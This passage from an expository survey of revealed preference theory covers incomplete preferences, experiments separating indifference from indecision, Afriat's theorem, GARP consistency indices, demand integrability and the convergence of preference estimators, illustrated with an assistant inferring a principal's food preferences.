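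Every preference that is transitive and ranks each option at least as good as itself has a representation of this kind. For each option z, let u_z(x) be 1 if x ≿ z and 0 otherwise. If x ≿ y, then by transitivity x ≿ z whenever y ≿ z, so u_z(x) ≥ u_z(y) for every z. Conversely, if u_z(x) ≥ u_z(y) for every z, then u_y(x) ≥ u_y(y) = 1, so x ≿ y. Özgür Evren and Efe Ok studied the harder problem of when all the functions can be continuous.

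The set is far from unique. We can apply a different strictly increasing function to each member, or add to the set any function that gives x at least as high a number as y whenever x ≿ y. Adding all such functions gives the largest set that represents the preference. Two sets represent the same preference exactly when expanding them in this way gives the same largest set.

Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Ok proved a more restrictive result in 2004 for lotteries, which are gambles with known probabilities. They assumed a continuity condition and the independence axiom, under which mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery in the same proportion does not change the preference between them. One lottery is then at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in some set. If the table's functions form such a set, an even chance of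 Amsterdam or Korea is better than a guaranteed trip to Brussels, even though the traveller can't compare Korea itself with Brussels. Under u₁ the gamble and Brussels both have an expected utility of 2, while under u₂ the gamble has 2.5 and Brussels has 1.

With lotteries, we can multiply a utility function in the set by a positive number or add a constant to it without changing the preference, but we can't apply just any increasing function. We can also add to the set any sum of its members with non-negative weights. Two sets represent the same preference over lotteries exactly when applying these operations and taking limits produces the same set from both.

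Such a set is easy to confuse with the set of utility functions that remain possible because the record is short. In both cases, only the comparisons on which all the functions agree are secure. More data can shrink the set that reflects the observer's ignorance, but the principal's indecision will remain however many lunches the assistant records. Any complete ranking that the assistant then uses must settle comparisons that she has not settled herself. Burone and Decancq (2026) reach a similar conclusion about measures of well-being in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*. Incomplete preferences give a range instead of a number for a person's well-being, and turning these ranges into a complete ranking of people requires a normative choice.

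### Experiments on indifference and indecision

The simplest way to tell indifference from an inability to compare is to ask people. Nielsen and Rigotti had 639 people compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. Participants could rank one gamble higher, rank both the same, or answer that they didn't know. An algorithm estimated their preferences from their rankings, ignoring the "don't know" answers. It then picked a gamble for them in a comparison they had not faced, which gave them some reason not to invent a preference. Although 39% of participants answered "don't know" at least once, these made up only about 3% of all answers.

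Some of their checks suggest that people understood the difference between a tie and "don't know". When both gambles were identical, 93% ranked them the same and fewer than 1% answered "don't know". People also tended to answer "don't know" about gambles that were further apart than the ones they ranked equal. Another check does not separate the two answers. If a gamble is tied with or incomparable to a reference gamble, a second gamble that pays more than the first in every case can't be worse than the reference. When participants strictly ranked the second gamble against the reference, they put it higher 87% of the time after "don't know" answers and 89% of the time after ties.

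In another treatment, Nielsen and Rigotti hid some of the payments. One gamble paid $14 or an unknown amount, and the other paid $14 or a different unknown amount. Asked which they preferred, 36% said they didn't know and 51% said they were indifferent. So people will say they don't know when they lack information, which is not quite the same as being unable to weigh two options they understand.

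When the same participants had to choose without the option of a tie or a "don't know", they reversed 14% of the strict preferences they had stated, and their choices violated transitivity far more often. Indifference and incompleteness could explain about a third of those violations. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) raises the related objection that forced comparisons give a choice made in conflict or indifference the same authority as a decisive one.

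Other experiments let people defer. Gerasimou had students choose from 50 menus of two to four pairs of gift cards, each pair worth £20, and analysed the choices of 273 of them. Students could select several pairs from a menu, and 135 of them could also decline to choose. If the computer later drew a menu that a student had declined, the student lost 30p of a £2.40 cash payment and had to choose after all. Of the 135, 69 declined at least once. Gerasimou (2026), who released the data under the same title, reports that utility maximisation best explains about 33% of all the students and the two models of incomplete preferences another 22%, allowing for up to five mistakes in 50 decisions. The dominant-choice model fitted 37 students best, and 30 of them had ties as well as incomparable pairs.

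But a student may select several options because they are undecided rather than indifferent. A student who selected everything on a menu received a random pair from it, which an undecided student might have welcomed. Students who could not defer selected everything on 8.5% of menus, compared with 6.9% for those who could. We would expect this difference if some undecided students selected everything because they could not defer.

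Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer found in 2006 that people would pay a small amount to postpone choices between a gamble and a sure sum. An indifferent person with settled tastes has no reason to pay. But someone might pay for flexibility because she expects to learn more about what she wants, or because her tastes may change. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill make this criticism of deferral experiments in general in *Difficult Decisions* (2025). Not paying is also ambiguous, since a person who expects to be just as undecided next week gains nothing by waiting.

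Letting people randomise avoids the delay. An indifferent person does not mind whether she, someone else or a coin decides, and Danan developed this point formally in *Randomization vs. Selection*. An undecided person may prefer the coin, but so may someone with complete preferences who wants to hedge. In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2019) let people randomise between a bet on an urn of unknown composition and lotteries with varying chances of winning. Randomising across a range of chances works like a small-improvement test, because someone who prefers a higher chance cannot be indifferent between the bet and all of those lotteries. About half the participants behaved as a model of incomplete preferences predicts, and neither mistakes nor intransitive indifference could explain the pattern.

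Halevy and colleagues designed a test that also limits how much hedging can explain. In each of 12 rounds, 218 students in Toronto bet on which of two shapes was larger. For each shape, they stated what chance of winning the same prize in a lottery would be as good as the bet, and they could give a range. If the computer drew a chance within that range, they received either the bet or a lottery with that chance of winning, with equal probability. They could also split their choice between the two shapes in any proportion.

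Suppose a student gives the range from 45% to 55% for both shapes. At 55%, she prefers mixing the lottery with a bet on the left shape to taking the lottery alone, and likewise for the right shape. Someone who likes hedging should also accept an even combination of the two mixtures over the lottery alone. But half of that combination is an even bet on the two shapes, which wins with a chance of exactly 50%, and the other half is the 55% lottery. Her total chance is therefore 52.5%, which is worse than the 55% from the lottery alone. So if her preferences are complete, a taste for hedging can't explain her answers.

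The students split their bets in 63% of rounds. Halevy and colleagues could attribute 32% of these split bets to indifference and 38% to complete preferences with a taste for hedging. They interpret the remaining 30%, which fitted neither explanation, as incomplete preferences. These answers contradict completeness only if the other assumptions hold, including a weak form of transitivity and that students treat each question separately. To support their interpretation, the researchers show that a model without completeness fits the stated ranges well, even though it keeps stronger versions of several other assumptions.

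Two pairs of shapes provide more direct evidence that indifference and indecision are different. One pair was squares and the other was rectangles with almost the same areas. Students bet correctly about equally often on both, 58% of the time for the squares and 55% for the rectangles. For the squares, half of the answers put both chances at exactly 50%, and 32% included a range. For the rectangles, where students had to weigh two side lengths, only 18% put both chances at 50%, and 54% included a range. An observer who saw only the bets would have missed this difference.

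These students all wanted to win the prize and were unsure only about the shapes. A diner, however, may know exactly what is in the curry and the lasagne and still be unable to rank them. Nielsen and Rigotti found that uncertainty about facts explained little of the indecision in their own experiment. When they told new participants the exact odds, 37% still said at least once that they didn't know how to rank two gambles, compared with 39% of the earlier participants.

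## Purchases at different prices and the bounds they set

When the principal shops for food, she chooses from a budget set, and the assistant can work out what each bundle she passed over would have cost. The assistant can learn more from a purchase than from a choice at the canteen because, if her preferences are locally nonsatiated, any bundle that cost less than the one she bought must be strictly worse for her.

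Suppose she buys only rice and lentils, and the assistant records three shopping trips. The bundle (4, 1) means 4 kilos of rice and 1 kilo of lentils, and prices are in pounds per kilo.

| Trip | Prices | Bought | Cost of (4, 1) | Cost of (1, 4) | Cost of (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (4, 1) | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | (2, 1) | (1, 4) | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | (3, 3) | 5 | 5 | 6 |

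Let xₜ be the bundle she buys on trip t at prices pₜ, so that a bundle y would cost pₜ · y on that trip. Then xₜ is directly revealed at least as good as y if pₜ · y ≤ pₜ · xₜ, and directly revealed better if y costs strictly less. As with menus, a chain of direct comparisons gives an indirect one. If any link in a chain from xₜ to y is strict, xₜ is revealed better than y.

The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids cycles that contain a strict step. If xₜ is revealed as good as xₛ, directly or indirectly, then xₛ must not be directly revealed better than xₜ. Cycles without a strict step are allowed, because the consumer may be indifferent among the bundles in them.

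On the third trip she paid £6 when each of the other two bundles cost £5, so (3, 3) is revealed better than both. On each of the first two trips she could not afford either of the bundles she didn't buy, so no chain connects (4, 1) with (1, 4), and GARP holds.

### Afriat's theorem

Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, state the theorem that Afriat proved in 1967. For any finite record of purchases at positive prices, the following are equivalent:

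1. Some locally nonsatiated preference rationalises the record.
2. The record satisfies GARP.
3. There are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ, one of each per purchase, such that uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ · (xₛ − xₜ) for every s and t.
4. Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function rationalises the record.

We can read uₜ as the utility of xₜ and the multiplier λₜ as the utility that one more pound would have added on trip t. A function is concave if its value at a weighted average of two bundles is at least the same weighted average of its values at those bundles. A concave utility function never rises above its tangent planes, and the inequalities impose this condition at the purchased bundles.

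Any solution to the inequalities gives a utility function:

U(x) = minₜ {uₜ + λₜ pₜ · (x − xₜ)}.

Each expression in braces is a plane that rises with the quantity of every good, and U at any bundle is the height of the lowest plane there. At xₜ, plane t has height uₜ and, by the inequalities, no other plane is lower, so U(xₜ) = uₜ. If she could afford y on trip t, then pₜ · (y − xₜ) ≤ 0, so plane t has a height of at most uₜ at y, and U(y) ≤ uₜ = U(xₜ). Each purchase therefore has the highest U of any bundle she could afford on that trip.

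It remains to show that GARP guarantees a solution. Dziewulski and colleagues sort the bundles into layers, starting at the top with those that no other bundle beats. The top layer gets u = 0 and λ = 1. Each bundle in the next layer gets a u low enough to lie under the existing planes. It then gets a λ large enough for its own plane to pass above the earlier points. Such a λ exists because she could not afford any higher-layer bundle when she bought the lower one. Bundles in the same layer share a value of u, and GARP ensures that none of them was strictly cheaper when she bought another.

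In practice, a computer can solve the inequalities by linear programming. For N purchases there are about N² of them in 2N unknowns.

### One solution among many

With all three multipliers equal to 1, the inequalities for the shopping trips require u₃ to exceed each of u₁ and u₂ by at least 1 and at most 3. Both (0, 1, 2) and (1, 0, 2) satisfy this. For a kilos of rice and b kilos of lentils, they give the functions

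U(a, b) = min{a + 2b − 6, 2a + b − 5, a + b − 4} and

V(a, b) = min{a + 2b − 5, 2a + b − 6, a + b − 4}.

U ranks (1, 4) above (4, 1), and V ranks them in the opposite order. The construction in the proof gives (−1, −1, 0), which ranks the two bundles equally, although the record doesn't show that she is indifferent between them. No strictly increasing function turns any of these three utility functions into another, so they represent different preferences.

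Solutions that rank all three purchases the same way can still rank other bundles differently. The numbers (0, 1, 3) also work with multipliers of 1. Under (0, 1, 2), 8.5 kilos of rice without lentils has a utility of 2.5, which is higher than the utility of 2 for (3, 3). Under (0, 1, 3), the rice still has a utility of 2.5, but (3, 3) has 3.

The sizes of the gaps between the numbers have no meaning. Any three numbers with u₃ the largest are part of some solution if λ₁ and λ₂ are large enough and λ₃ is small enough. For example, (0, 1, 100) works with multipliers (34, 33, 1). Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, uses Afriat's theorem to infer what a radar is optimising from its responses to a drone. He argues that a single best estimate of the utility function is not useful because so many solutions fit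 the same choices, and he works with the set of solutions instead.

### Bounds on bundles she has not bought

The concavity of U comes from the construction, so it is not evidence about the principal. By Afriat's theorem, if any locally nonsatiated preference fits a finite record of purchases, a concave utility function fits it too. Concavity implies convex preferences, meaning a mixture of two bundles is at least as good as the worse of the two. Someone who likes rice and lentils separately but dislikes having both violates this. Her indifference curves have dents, and when the budget line is straight she always does better outside a dent than in it. Filling in the dents would not change any of her purchases, so we cannot detect them from purchases made on a straight budget line.

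In 1982, Hal Varian worked out how far a record of purchases restricts the indifference curve through a bundle the buyer has never bought. For example, the bundle z = (4, 1.5) contains more than (4, 1), which is revealed to be at least as good as everything that cost up to £6 on the first trip, so the buyer prefers z to all of those bundles. On the third trip z would have cost £5.50, so the buyer prefers (3, 3) to z.

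If she had 5 kilos of rice, she would need more than 0.5 but less than 1.5 kilos of lentils to be indifferent to z. The lower limit holds because (5, 0.5) cost £6 on the first trip, and the upper limit holds because (5, 1.5) contains more than z. With 3.5 kilos of rice, she would need more than 1.5 kilos of lentils to make up for the missing rice, but no more than 2.25, because (3.5, 2.25) lies halfway between z and (3, 3), and convexity makes it at least as good as z.

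Varian considers every price at which the consumer could buy a bundle z without violating GARP. If buying z at each of these prices would reveal it better than another bundle, that other bundle lies below the indifference curve through z. Similarly, a bundle lies above the curve if buying it at every price consistent with GARP would reveal it better than z.

These bounds can be wrong if her preferences are not convex, as Halevy, Persitz and Zrill (2013) show in a working version of *Parametric Recoverability of Preferences*. In their example, someone divides money between two assets, only one of which will pay out, with equal chances for each. The utility function √(larger holding) + ¼√(smaller holding) rationalises two purchases. Varian's bounds rank the unobserved portfolio (1.39, 1.39) above (0.39, 1.806), but the utility function gives the first 1.47 and the second 1.50. The bounds fail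 here because they are derived by assuming that every portfolio would be bought at some prices, and there are portfolios this person would not buy at any prices.

GARP also limits what the principal will buy next, even without convexity. Suppose she has £5 to spend at prices (1, 1). If she bought more than 4 kilos of rice, her new bundle would have cost less on the first trip than the £6 she spent on (4, 1), so (4, 1) would be revealed better. But she can also afford (4, 1) now, so choosing the new bundle instead would violate GARP. The same reasoning with (1, 4) rules out less than 1 kilo of rice. The assistant can predict only that she will buy between 1 and 4 kilos.

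### When purchases contradict each other

Many records violate GARP. In an experiment by Choi and colleagues, 47 people each made 50 investment choices, and Halevy, Persitz and Zrill (2016) count only 12 whose choices satisfy it. A violation need not be a mistake. Suppose a shopper likes a packet of rice and a packet of lentils equally, and has enough money for only one. She might buy the rice when it costs £3 and the lentils £2, and the lentils when the prices are reversed. This violates GARP, but she got the most utility she could each time, because she had no other use for the pound she would have saved by buying the cheaper packet.

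Afriat's efficiency index, also called the critical cost efficiency index, measures how serious the violations are. For a number e between 0 and 1, we count xₜ as revealed at least as good as y only if y would have cost at most e times what the consumer spent on xₜ, and as revealed better only if y would have cost strictly less than that. Lowering e discards comparisons, and the index is the highest e below which no cycle with a strict step remains.

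Suppose she spends £10 on x on Monday, when y costs £8, and £10 on y on Tuesday, when x costs £9. Each bundle is revealed better than the other. Once e falls below 0.9, Tuesday's comparison disappears, which breaks the cycle, so the index is 0.9. With more purchases, a computer has to test GARP only around the values of e at which some comparison appears or disappears. These values are the ratios of the cost of one purchased bundle to the amount spent on another.

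*Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that the index can equal 1 even when GARP fails. This would happen here if x had cost exactly £10 on Tuesday, because any e below 1 would then break the cycle. Varian's index instead allows a separate reduction for each budget, so it can reduce Tuesday's by 10% and leave Monday's unchanged. The Houtman–Maks index is based on the largest consistent subset of purchases, which here contains one of the two. The money pump index is the share of her spending that a trader could gain by buying each bundle on the day it is cheaper and selling it to her on the other day. Here that is £3 of £20, or 15%.

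An index of 0.95 means that some utility function ranks every purchase at least as high as all bundles that were more than 5% cheaper. It does not mean that the shopper wasted 5% of her money. She may have failed to find the best bundle for her money, or she may have paid too much to reach the utility she was aiming for. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) proves that purchase data cannot distinguish these explanations. The assistant can keep only the comparisons with bundles that were at least 5% cheaper, so its bounds on her indifference curves widen.

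Scores in experiments are usually high. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 1,055 supermarket customers in China 22 decisions about dividing money between two risky accounts. The average index was 0.941, and 28.2% of customers had no violations. Only 1.5% of simulated participants who chose at random scored above 0.9. The paper cites three earlier experiments on risk, with averages of 0.881, 0.937 and 0.979.

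The same customers' monthly purchases of meat and vegetables over two years had an average index of 0.946, but this is weaker evidence of a stable ranking. Chen and colleagues shuffled each person's spending shares across the different budgets and tested whether the actual choices scored higher than at least 95% of the shuffled ones. The actual choices passed this test for 77% of people in the experiment but only 23% in the supermarket. People's scores in the two settings were also uncorrelated, so the assistant can't assume that someone who invests consistently also shops consistently.

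### Her inconsistency and the observer's formula

Afriat's utility function has two numbers for every purchase, which makes it hard to interpret. Researchers often prefer a formula with one or two parameters, such as a degree of risk aversion, but such a formula rarely fits perfectly, even when the buyer is consistent. Halevy, Persitz and Zrill (2018) split the misfit into a part due to the buyer's inconsistency and a part due to the formula.

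We can measure how well a utility function fits a shopper's record by calculating the least she could have spent on each trip to get a bundle the function ranks at least as high as the one she bought, then dividing that by what she did spend. If the ratio is 1 for every purchase, the function rationalises the record. Otherwise, we can combine the shortfalls from 1 into one number, such as the square root of their average square.

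We can try this on the three shopping trips. If utility is a + b, the bundle she bought on the first trip, (4, 1), has a utility of 5. She spent £6 on it but could have reached the same utility by buying 5 kilos of rice for £5, so the shortfall is 1/6. The second trip has the same shortfall and the third has none, which gives a misfit of 0.136. If utility is a × b, the cheapest bundle as good as (4, 1) would have cost £5.66, and the misfit is only 0.047. Since her purchases satisfy GARP, all of the misfit in both cases is misspecification, meaning that the formula is wrong for her.

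For records that violate GARP, Halevy and colleagues prove that the smallest misfit achievable with any continuous and locally nonsatiated utility function equals Varian's index. This part of the misfit comes from the buyer's inconsistency, and the rest comes from the formula chosen for the utility function. In the experiment by Choi and colleagues, one participant was perfectly consistent but had a misfit of 0.132 under a two-parameter model of risk preferences. Another had a misfit of only 0.056, about half of it from inconsistency. An observer who looked only at total misfit might wrongly conclude that the first participant was less consistent.

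Halevy and colleagues also tested whether their method predicts choices better than the usual one, which picks the parameters whose predicted bundles lie closest to the chosen ones. They had 203 students choose from 22 budgets, estimated each student's parameters in both ways, and then offered nine pairs of portfolios for which the two estimates predicted different choices. Their method predicted 54% of these choices correctly, a small advantage. Among the 29 students whose preferences both methods estimated to be non-convex, it predicted 62.5% correctly.

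### Other budgets, longer records and weaker axioms

Convexity becomes testable when prices depend on the quantity bought. In 2009, Françoise Forges and Enrico Minelli proved that GARP still guarantees a continuous and strictly increasing utility function with such prices, but the function may not be concave. Suppose a kilos of rice and b kilos of lentils cost a² + b² pounds, so each extra kilo costs more than the last. With £16, the principal once buys (4, 0) and once (0, 4). These choices satisfy GARP if she is indifferent between the two bundles. If her preferences were convex, (2, 2) would be at least as good as either, and she should have bought (2.5, 2.5), which contains more and costs only £12.50. Bulk discounts do not create this problem because, as Dziewulski and colleagues explain, a concave utility function is again available whenever all the price functions are concave.

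An infinite set of purchases can also rule out a continuous utility function. Philip Reny proved in 2015 that, however many purchases there are, they satisfy GARP exactly when an increasing utility function with convex preferences rationalises them, but that this function need not be continuous or concave. In one of his examples, a buyer first chooses (1, 0) at prices (1, 1), when (0, 1) costs the same. The buyer then makes an infinite sequence of purchases at prices (1, 2), each revealed better than all the earlier ones, and the bundles come arbitrarily close to (0, 1). If utility were continuous, (0, 1) would have to be better than (1, 0), which the first purchase rules out.

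The assistant may also know more about the options than that more is better. Nishimura, Ok and Quah (2016), in *A Comprehensive Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, extend Afriat's theorem to any set of options with a given order of better and worse. A chosen option is then revealed to be at least as good as everything that ranks below some available option in that order, including options that were not on the menu. The choices satisfy GARP with these added comparisons exactly when some preference fits both the choices and the order. Under mild conditions on the options and menus, a finite record that passes this test also has a continuous utility function. The extended theorem does not guarantee that this function is concave, because there may be no way to mix the options.

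An additional assumption about preferences can settle the comparison that the three shopping trips left open. Suppose the numbers in each bundle are amounts of money, in pounds, and the principal receives the first if a fair coin lands heads and the second if it lands tails. Then (4, 1) and (1, 4) offer the same chances of the same amounts, so she is indifferent between them if her preferences depend only on those chances. The assumption can also rule out choices that GARP allows. If she buys (1, 0) at prices (2, 1), that single purchase can't violate GARP, but she could have spent the same amount on (0, 2), which gives her twice as much money with the same probability.

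When purchases of three or more goods satisfy the weak axiom but still form a cycle, no utility function fits them. *The Theory of Weak Revealed Preference* (Aguiar, Hjertstrand and Serrano, 2019) shows how to recover a rule for comparing any two bundles from such records. It gives each pair of purchases its own utility function and combines these functions into the rule, which can produce cycles. A rule of this kind fits a finite record exactly when the record satisfies a version of the weak axiom that allows ties.

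Varian's bounds can fail on these records. Aguiar and colleagues describe three purchases that form a cycle and a fourth bundle that was affordable each time, so all three are revealed better than it. But whatever the prices when the buyer purchases the fourth bundle, she could also afford at least one of the other three, so buying it would always violate the weak axiom. This leaves Varian's method with no prices to use, and it would allow the fourth bundle to be the worst of all, even worse than an empty basket. Aguiar and colleagues avoid this by calculating the bounds separately for each pair of purchases and then combining them. They also find records of this kind that no convex preference fits, so convexity can be tested even with ordinary budgets if the observer doesn't assume transitivity.

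## When enough data leave only one ranking

Several rankings fit the three shopping trips, and two of them put (4, 1) and (1, 4) in opposite orders. With enough further trips, the rankings that fit may converge to the principal's own, but this depends on assumptions about her preferences that the assistant cannot confirm from any finite record of her choices.

### From a complete demand function to a preference

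Suppose the assistant knows which bundle f(p, m) she would buy at every combination of prices p and income m. We call f her demand function. The integrability problem is to find out whether some preference generates a given demand function and, if so, which one. Economists have worked on it since Giovanni Antonelli's 1886 study.

The classical test uses the Slutsky matrix, which has an entry for each pair of goods:

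sᵢⱼ = ∂fᵢ/∂pⱼ + (∂fᵢ/∂m) fⱼ.

Let good i be rice and good j be lentils. The first term is the change in her rice purchases as lentils get more expensive. The second term corrects for the price rise also leaving her poorer. Their sum is the effect of the price rise on her rice purchases when she receives just enough extra money to afford her old bundle. If a preference generates a smooth demand function, the matrix is symmetric (sᵢⱼ = sⱼᵢ) and negative semi-definite. Negative semi-definiteness implies that she never buys more of a good when its price rises and she is compensated in this way.

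With two goods, symmetry follows automatically if she spends all her income and responds only to relative prices. It restricts her behaviour only when there are three or more goods, which is also when the weak axiom can fail to rule out cycles.

Leonid Hurwicz and Hirofumi Uzawa proved in 1971 that the two conditions are also sufficient for a buyer who spends all her income and whose demand is smooth enough. Their proof also required a strong bound on how fast her purchases change with income. Later work removed that bound, and *Non-smooth integrability theory* (Hosoya, 2024) extends the result to demand functions with kinks. These functions must be locally Lipschitz, meaning that over any closed and bounded range of positive prices and incomes, her purchases change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in prices and income. The Slutsky matrix may not exist at a kink, but it only has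 to meet the two conditions almost everywhere.

Hosoya also shows how to calculate a utility function. The assistant fixes some reference prices and works out what income at those prices would be exactly as good for her as bundle x. It starts from prices and an income at which she buys x, and moves the prices gradually towards the reference prices. At each step it changes her income by the change in the cost of whatever she is then buying. The income at the end is the utility of x. If E(q) is the income she needs at prices q, this amounts to solving

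∂E/∂qᵢ = fᵢ(q, E(q)).

Suppose the principal always spends half her income on rice and half on lentils. With £12 at prices (1, 4), she buys (6, 1.5). The solution that starts there is E(q) = 6√(q₁q₂), so at reference prices (1, 1) she would need £6. The same calculation for any bundle of a kilos of rice and b kilos of lentils gives the utility function 2√(ab).

The calculated function may differ from the one that generated the demand. In an example from Hosoya, the buyer maximises √a + b. She spends everything on the first good until her income passes a threshold, then starts buying the second, which puts a kink in her demand. At reference prices (1, 1), the calculation gives √a + b − ¼ if √a + b is at least ½, and (√a + b)² otherwise. This is a strictly increasing function of √a + b, so it represents the same ranking.

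### When one demand function fits two preferences

The calculation can go wrong if the equation for E has more than one solution. One condition that prevents this is income-Lipschitzian demand, which means that at fixed prices, her purchases change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in her income. The multiple may differ from one closed and bounded range of positive prices and incomes to another.

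Without such a bound, a differential equation can have more than one solution from the same starting point. For example, if c(t) starts at 0 and grows at the rate √c, it can stay at 0 forever or follow t²/4. This is possible because, near 0, a tiny change in c produces a far larger change in √c. If her purchases respond to income in this way, the assistant may start from one bundle and arrive at two different incomes.

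Mas-Colell (1977), in *The Recoverability of Consumers' Preferences from Market Demand Behavior*, showed that two different preferences can produce the same continuous demand function. As Kübler, Malhotra and Polemarchakis explain in *Exact inference from finite market data* (2022), both preferences in his example are monotone and strictly convex, but one ranks some bundle x above another bundle y, while the other ranks y above x. Every purchase the assistant could ever record would fit both preferences, but a single choice from the menu {x, y} would tell them apart.

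The bound on income effects is not quite enough for uniqueness, because there may be bundles she would not buy at any prices. Suppose she always buys equal amounts of rice (a) and lentils (b). The utility function min{a, b} generates this demand, but so does min{a, b} − |a − b|, which could describe someone who dislikes leftovers. The first function ranks (2, 4) above (1, 1), and the second reverses that order.

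Hosoya (2020), in *Recoverability revisited*, therefore adds the condition that the bundles she would buy at some prices cover a wide enough range. If her demand is also income-Lipschitzian, it comes from exactly one upper semi-continuous preference. Upper semi-continuity, which is half of continuity, means that if every bundle in a convergent sequence is at least as good as x, so is the limit. *The Relationship between Consumer Theories with and without Utility Maximization* (2024) instead derives a unique continuous preference when the prices at which she would buy each bundle are a locally Lipschitz function of that bundle. It leaves open whether this condition covers any demand function that the income-Lipschitzian condition excludes.

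In practice the assistant can only estimate her demand function. If small errors in demand could cause large errors in utility, the calculation would be of little use. Hosoya's 2024 paper proves that as the estimates approach her true demand function, the calculated utilities approach the true ones for all bundles with positive amounts of every good. For this result, the estimates and the true function must all be locally Lipschitz and cover every such bundle, and the prices at which she would buy a bundle must vary continuously with the bundle.

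The condition on the true function matters even when every estimate satisfies it. Hosoya gives a sequence of demand functions in which two goods become increasingly close complements. Under each function, the buyer would choose any bundle with positive amounts of both goods at some prices and income. In the limit, however, the buyer chooses only equal amounts, so, as with the principal, the choices don't reveal whether the buyer dislikes leftovers.

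In 1978, Mas-Colell studied growing lists of purchases rather than complete demand functions. Assuming an income-Lipschitz condition and a further condition at the boundary, he showed that if the purchases come arbitrarily close to covering all prices, any sequence of preferences that fits more and more of the purchases converges to the buyer's own.

### Pairwise choices that close in on one preference

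Chambers and colleagues prove a similar theorem for choices between two options, which can be lotteries or plans for future consumption as well as bundles of goods. The observer presents more and more pairs, sees one acceptable option from each, and at each stage selects some preference that fits all the choices so far.

The observer considers a class of continuous and complete preferences, which need not be transitive. Each preference must be locally strict, meaning that whenever x is at least as good as y, there are options x′ near x and y′ near y with x′ strictly preferred to y′. The class must be closed, meaning that it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of preferences in it. The experiment must also be exhaustive. The options it uses must come arbitrarily close to every possible option, and it must eventually offer a choice between every pair of them.

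Suppose that at every stage some preference in the class fits the answers so far, and the observer selects one that does. The theorem states that, whichever ones the observer selects, they converge to a single preference, the only one in the class that fits all the answers. Convergence implies that if this limit ranks x strictly above y, then from some stage on the selected preferences do too, and they rank all pairs close enough to x and y the same way.

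Two different locally strict preferences, A and B, cannot both fit the choices from an exhaustive experiment. They must rank some pair of options, x and y, in strictly opposite orders. Even if A has a tie where B has a strict preference, local strictness supplies a nearby pair that they rank this way. By continuity, they also rank any two options close enough to x and y in opposite orders. The experiment eventually offers such a pair, and the choice contradicts A or B.

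A non-exhaustive experiment may leave out, say, bundles with more than 10 kilos of rice. For a general class of preferences, choices among smaller bundles don't determine how the chooser ranks the larger ones. Without local strictness, the class could include total indifference, which is consistent with any choice.

The reason the class must be closed is less obvious. In an example from Chambers and colleagues, the options are the numbers from 0 to 1, which we can think of as shares of a cake. The principal always prefers a larger share, and the assistant never asks about a share of 0. The experiment can still be exhaustive, because the shares it uses can come arbitrarily close to 0.

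For each whole number k ≥ 2, let the utility function uₖ assign 1 to having no cake, 0 to a share of 1/k, and 1 to the whole cake, with straight lines in between. If the smallest share in the questions so far is one fiftieth, u₅₀ fits all her answers, because it rises from that share to the whole cake. But it ranks having no cake as highly as having the whole cake. When the assistant asks about smaller shares, it can move to a larger k and make the same mistake. As k grows, these preferences converge to one under which having no cake is exactly as good as having any other share.

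Each uₖ is locally strict, but the limit isn't, so the class of all locally strict preferences on these options is not closed. By the argument about A and B, the principal's own preference is the only locally strict one that fits the infinite list of answers. But the assistant may never get close to it, because at each finite stage it can select a preference that is wrong about the option of having no cake. Chambers and colleagues add that this can happen for any chooser's preference and any experiment, and that the selected preferences can even converge to total indifference.

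The assistant can avoid the problem by assuming that more cake is always better, which excludes every uₖ. For bundles of goods, Chambers and colleagues assume that the chooser strictly prefers a bundle with more of every good. They also assume a weak form of transitivity: if x ≿ y ≻ z ≿ w, then x ≿ w. The preferences that satisfy both assumptions form a closed class and are locally strict.

Full transitivity cannot replace the weaker form, because transitive preferences can converge to an intransitive one. In an example due to Birgit Grodal, the indifference curves squeeze closer together near one bundle and, in the limit, many of them pass through it. That bundle then ties with others that do not tie with each other. One remedy is to consider only utility functions for which the utility added by an extra unit of any good lies between two fixed positive bounds. This prevents the squeezing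 and keeps the limit transitive.

Gorno (2019) studies which combinations of menus and admissible preferences ensure identification under partial observability. Chambers and colleagues also study how estimates behave as data accumulate, and the cake example shows that the two questions can have different answers.

### When she sometimes picks the worse option

If the principal makes mistakes, there may be no preference in the class that fits all her answers. Chambers and colleagues then choose the preference that contradicts the fewest answers. They call this the Kemeny-minimizing estimator, after a measure of the distance between rankings.

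The observer doesn't need to model her mistakes. She may err more often on some pairs than on others, as long as she picks the option she prefers in each pair more than half the time. The observer must draw the options independently at random from a distribution that covers the whole set and almost never produces a tie. The result still requires local strictness and closedness. Under these conditions, the estimate converges in probability to her preference as the number of questions grows.

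Suppose she picks the better option 60% of the time. Her true ranking then matches about 60% of her answers. A ranking that reverses a tenth of the pairs matches about 58%, because it matches 60% of the answers about the other pairs but only 40% of the answers about the reversed ones. In a short record, the wrong ranking could match more answers by luck, but in a long one the true ranking will almost certainly match more. If she picked the better option only 51% of the time, the gap would shrink from 2 percentage points to 0.2.

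The number of questions needed also depends on how flexible the class is. Statisticians measure this by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of questions for which some set of questions exists such that every pattern of answers fits a preference in the class. When the VC dimension is finite, the number of questions that brings the estimate within a distance η of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ is at most of the order of

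(1/r(η)²) ln(1/δ).

Here r(η) is the smallest possible gap in expected agreement between a true preference and one that is at least η away from it. If r(η) is ten times smaller, the bound is 100 times larger.

Expected-utility preferences over a fixed list of prizes have a finite VC dimension, but the class of all monotone preferences over bundles does not. We can choose any number of bundles, none containing more of everything than another, and for every order we might put them in, some monotone preference ranks them that way. The estimator still converges for this class, but the theorem doesn't give a single number of questions that is enough for every preference in it.

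### When converging preferences give converging utilities

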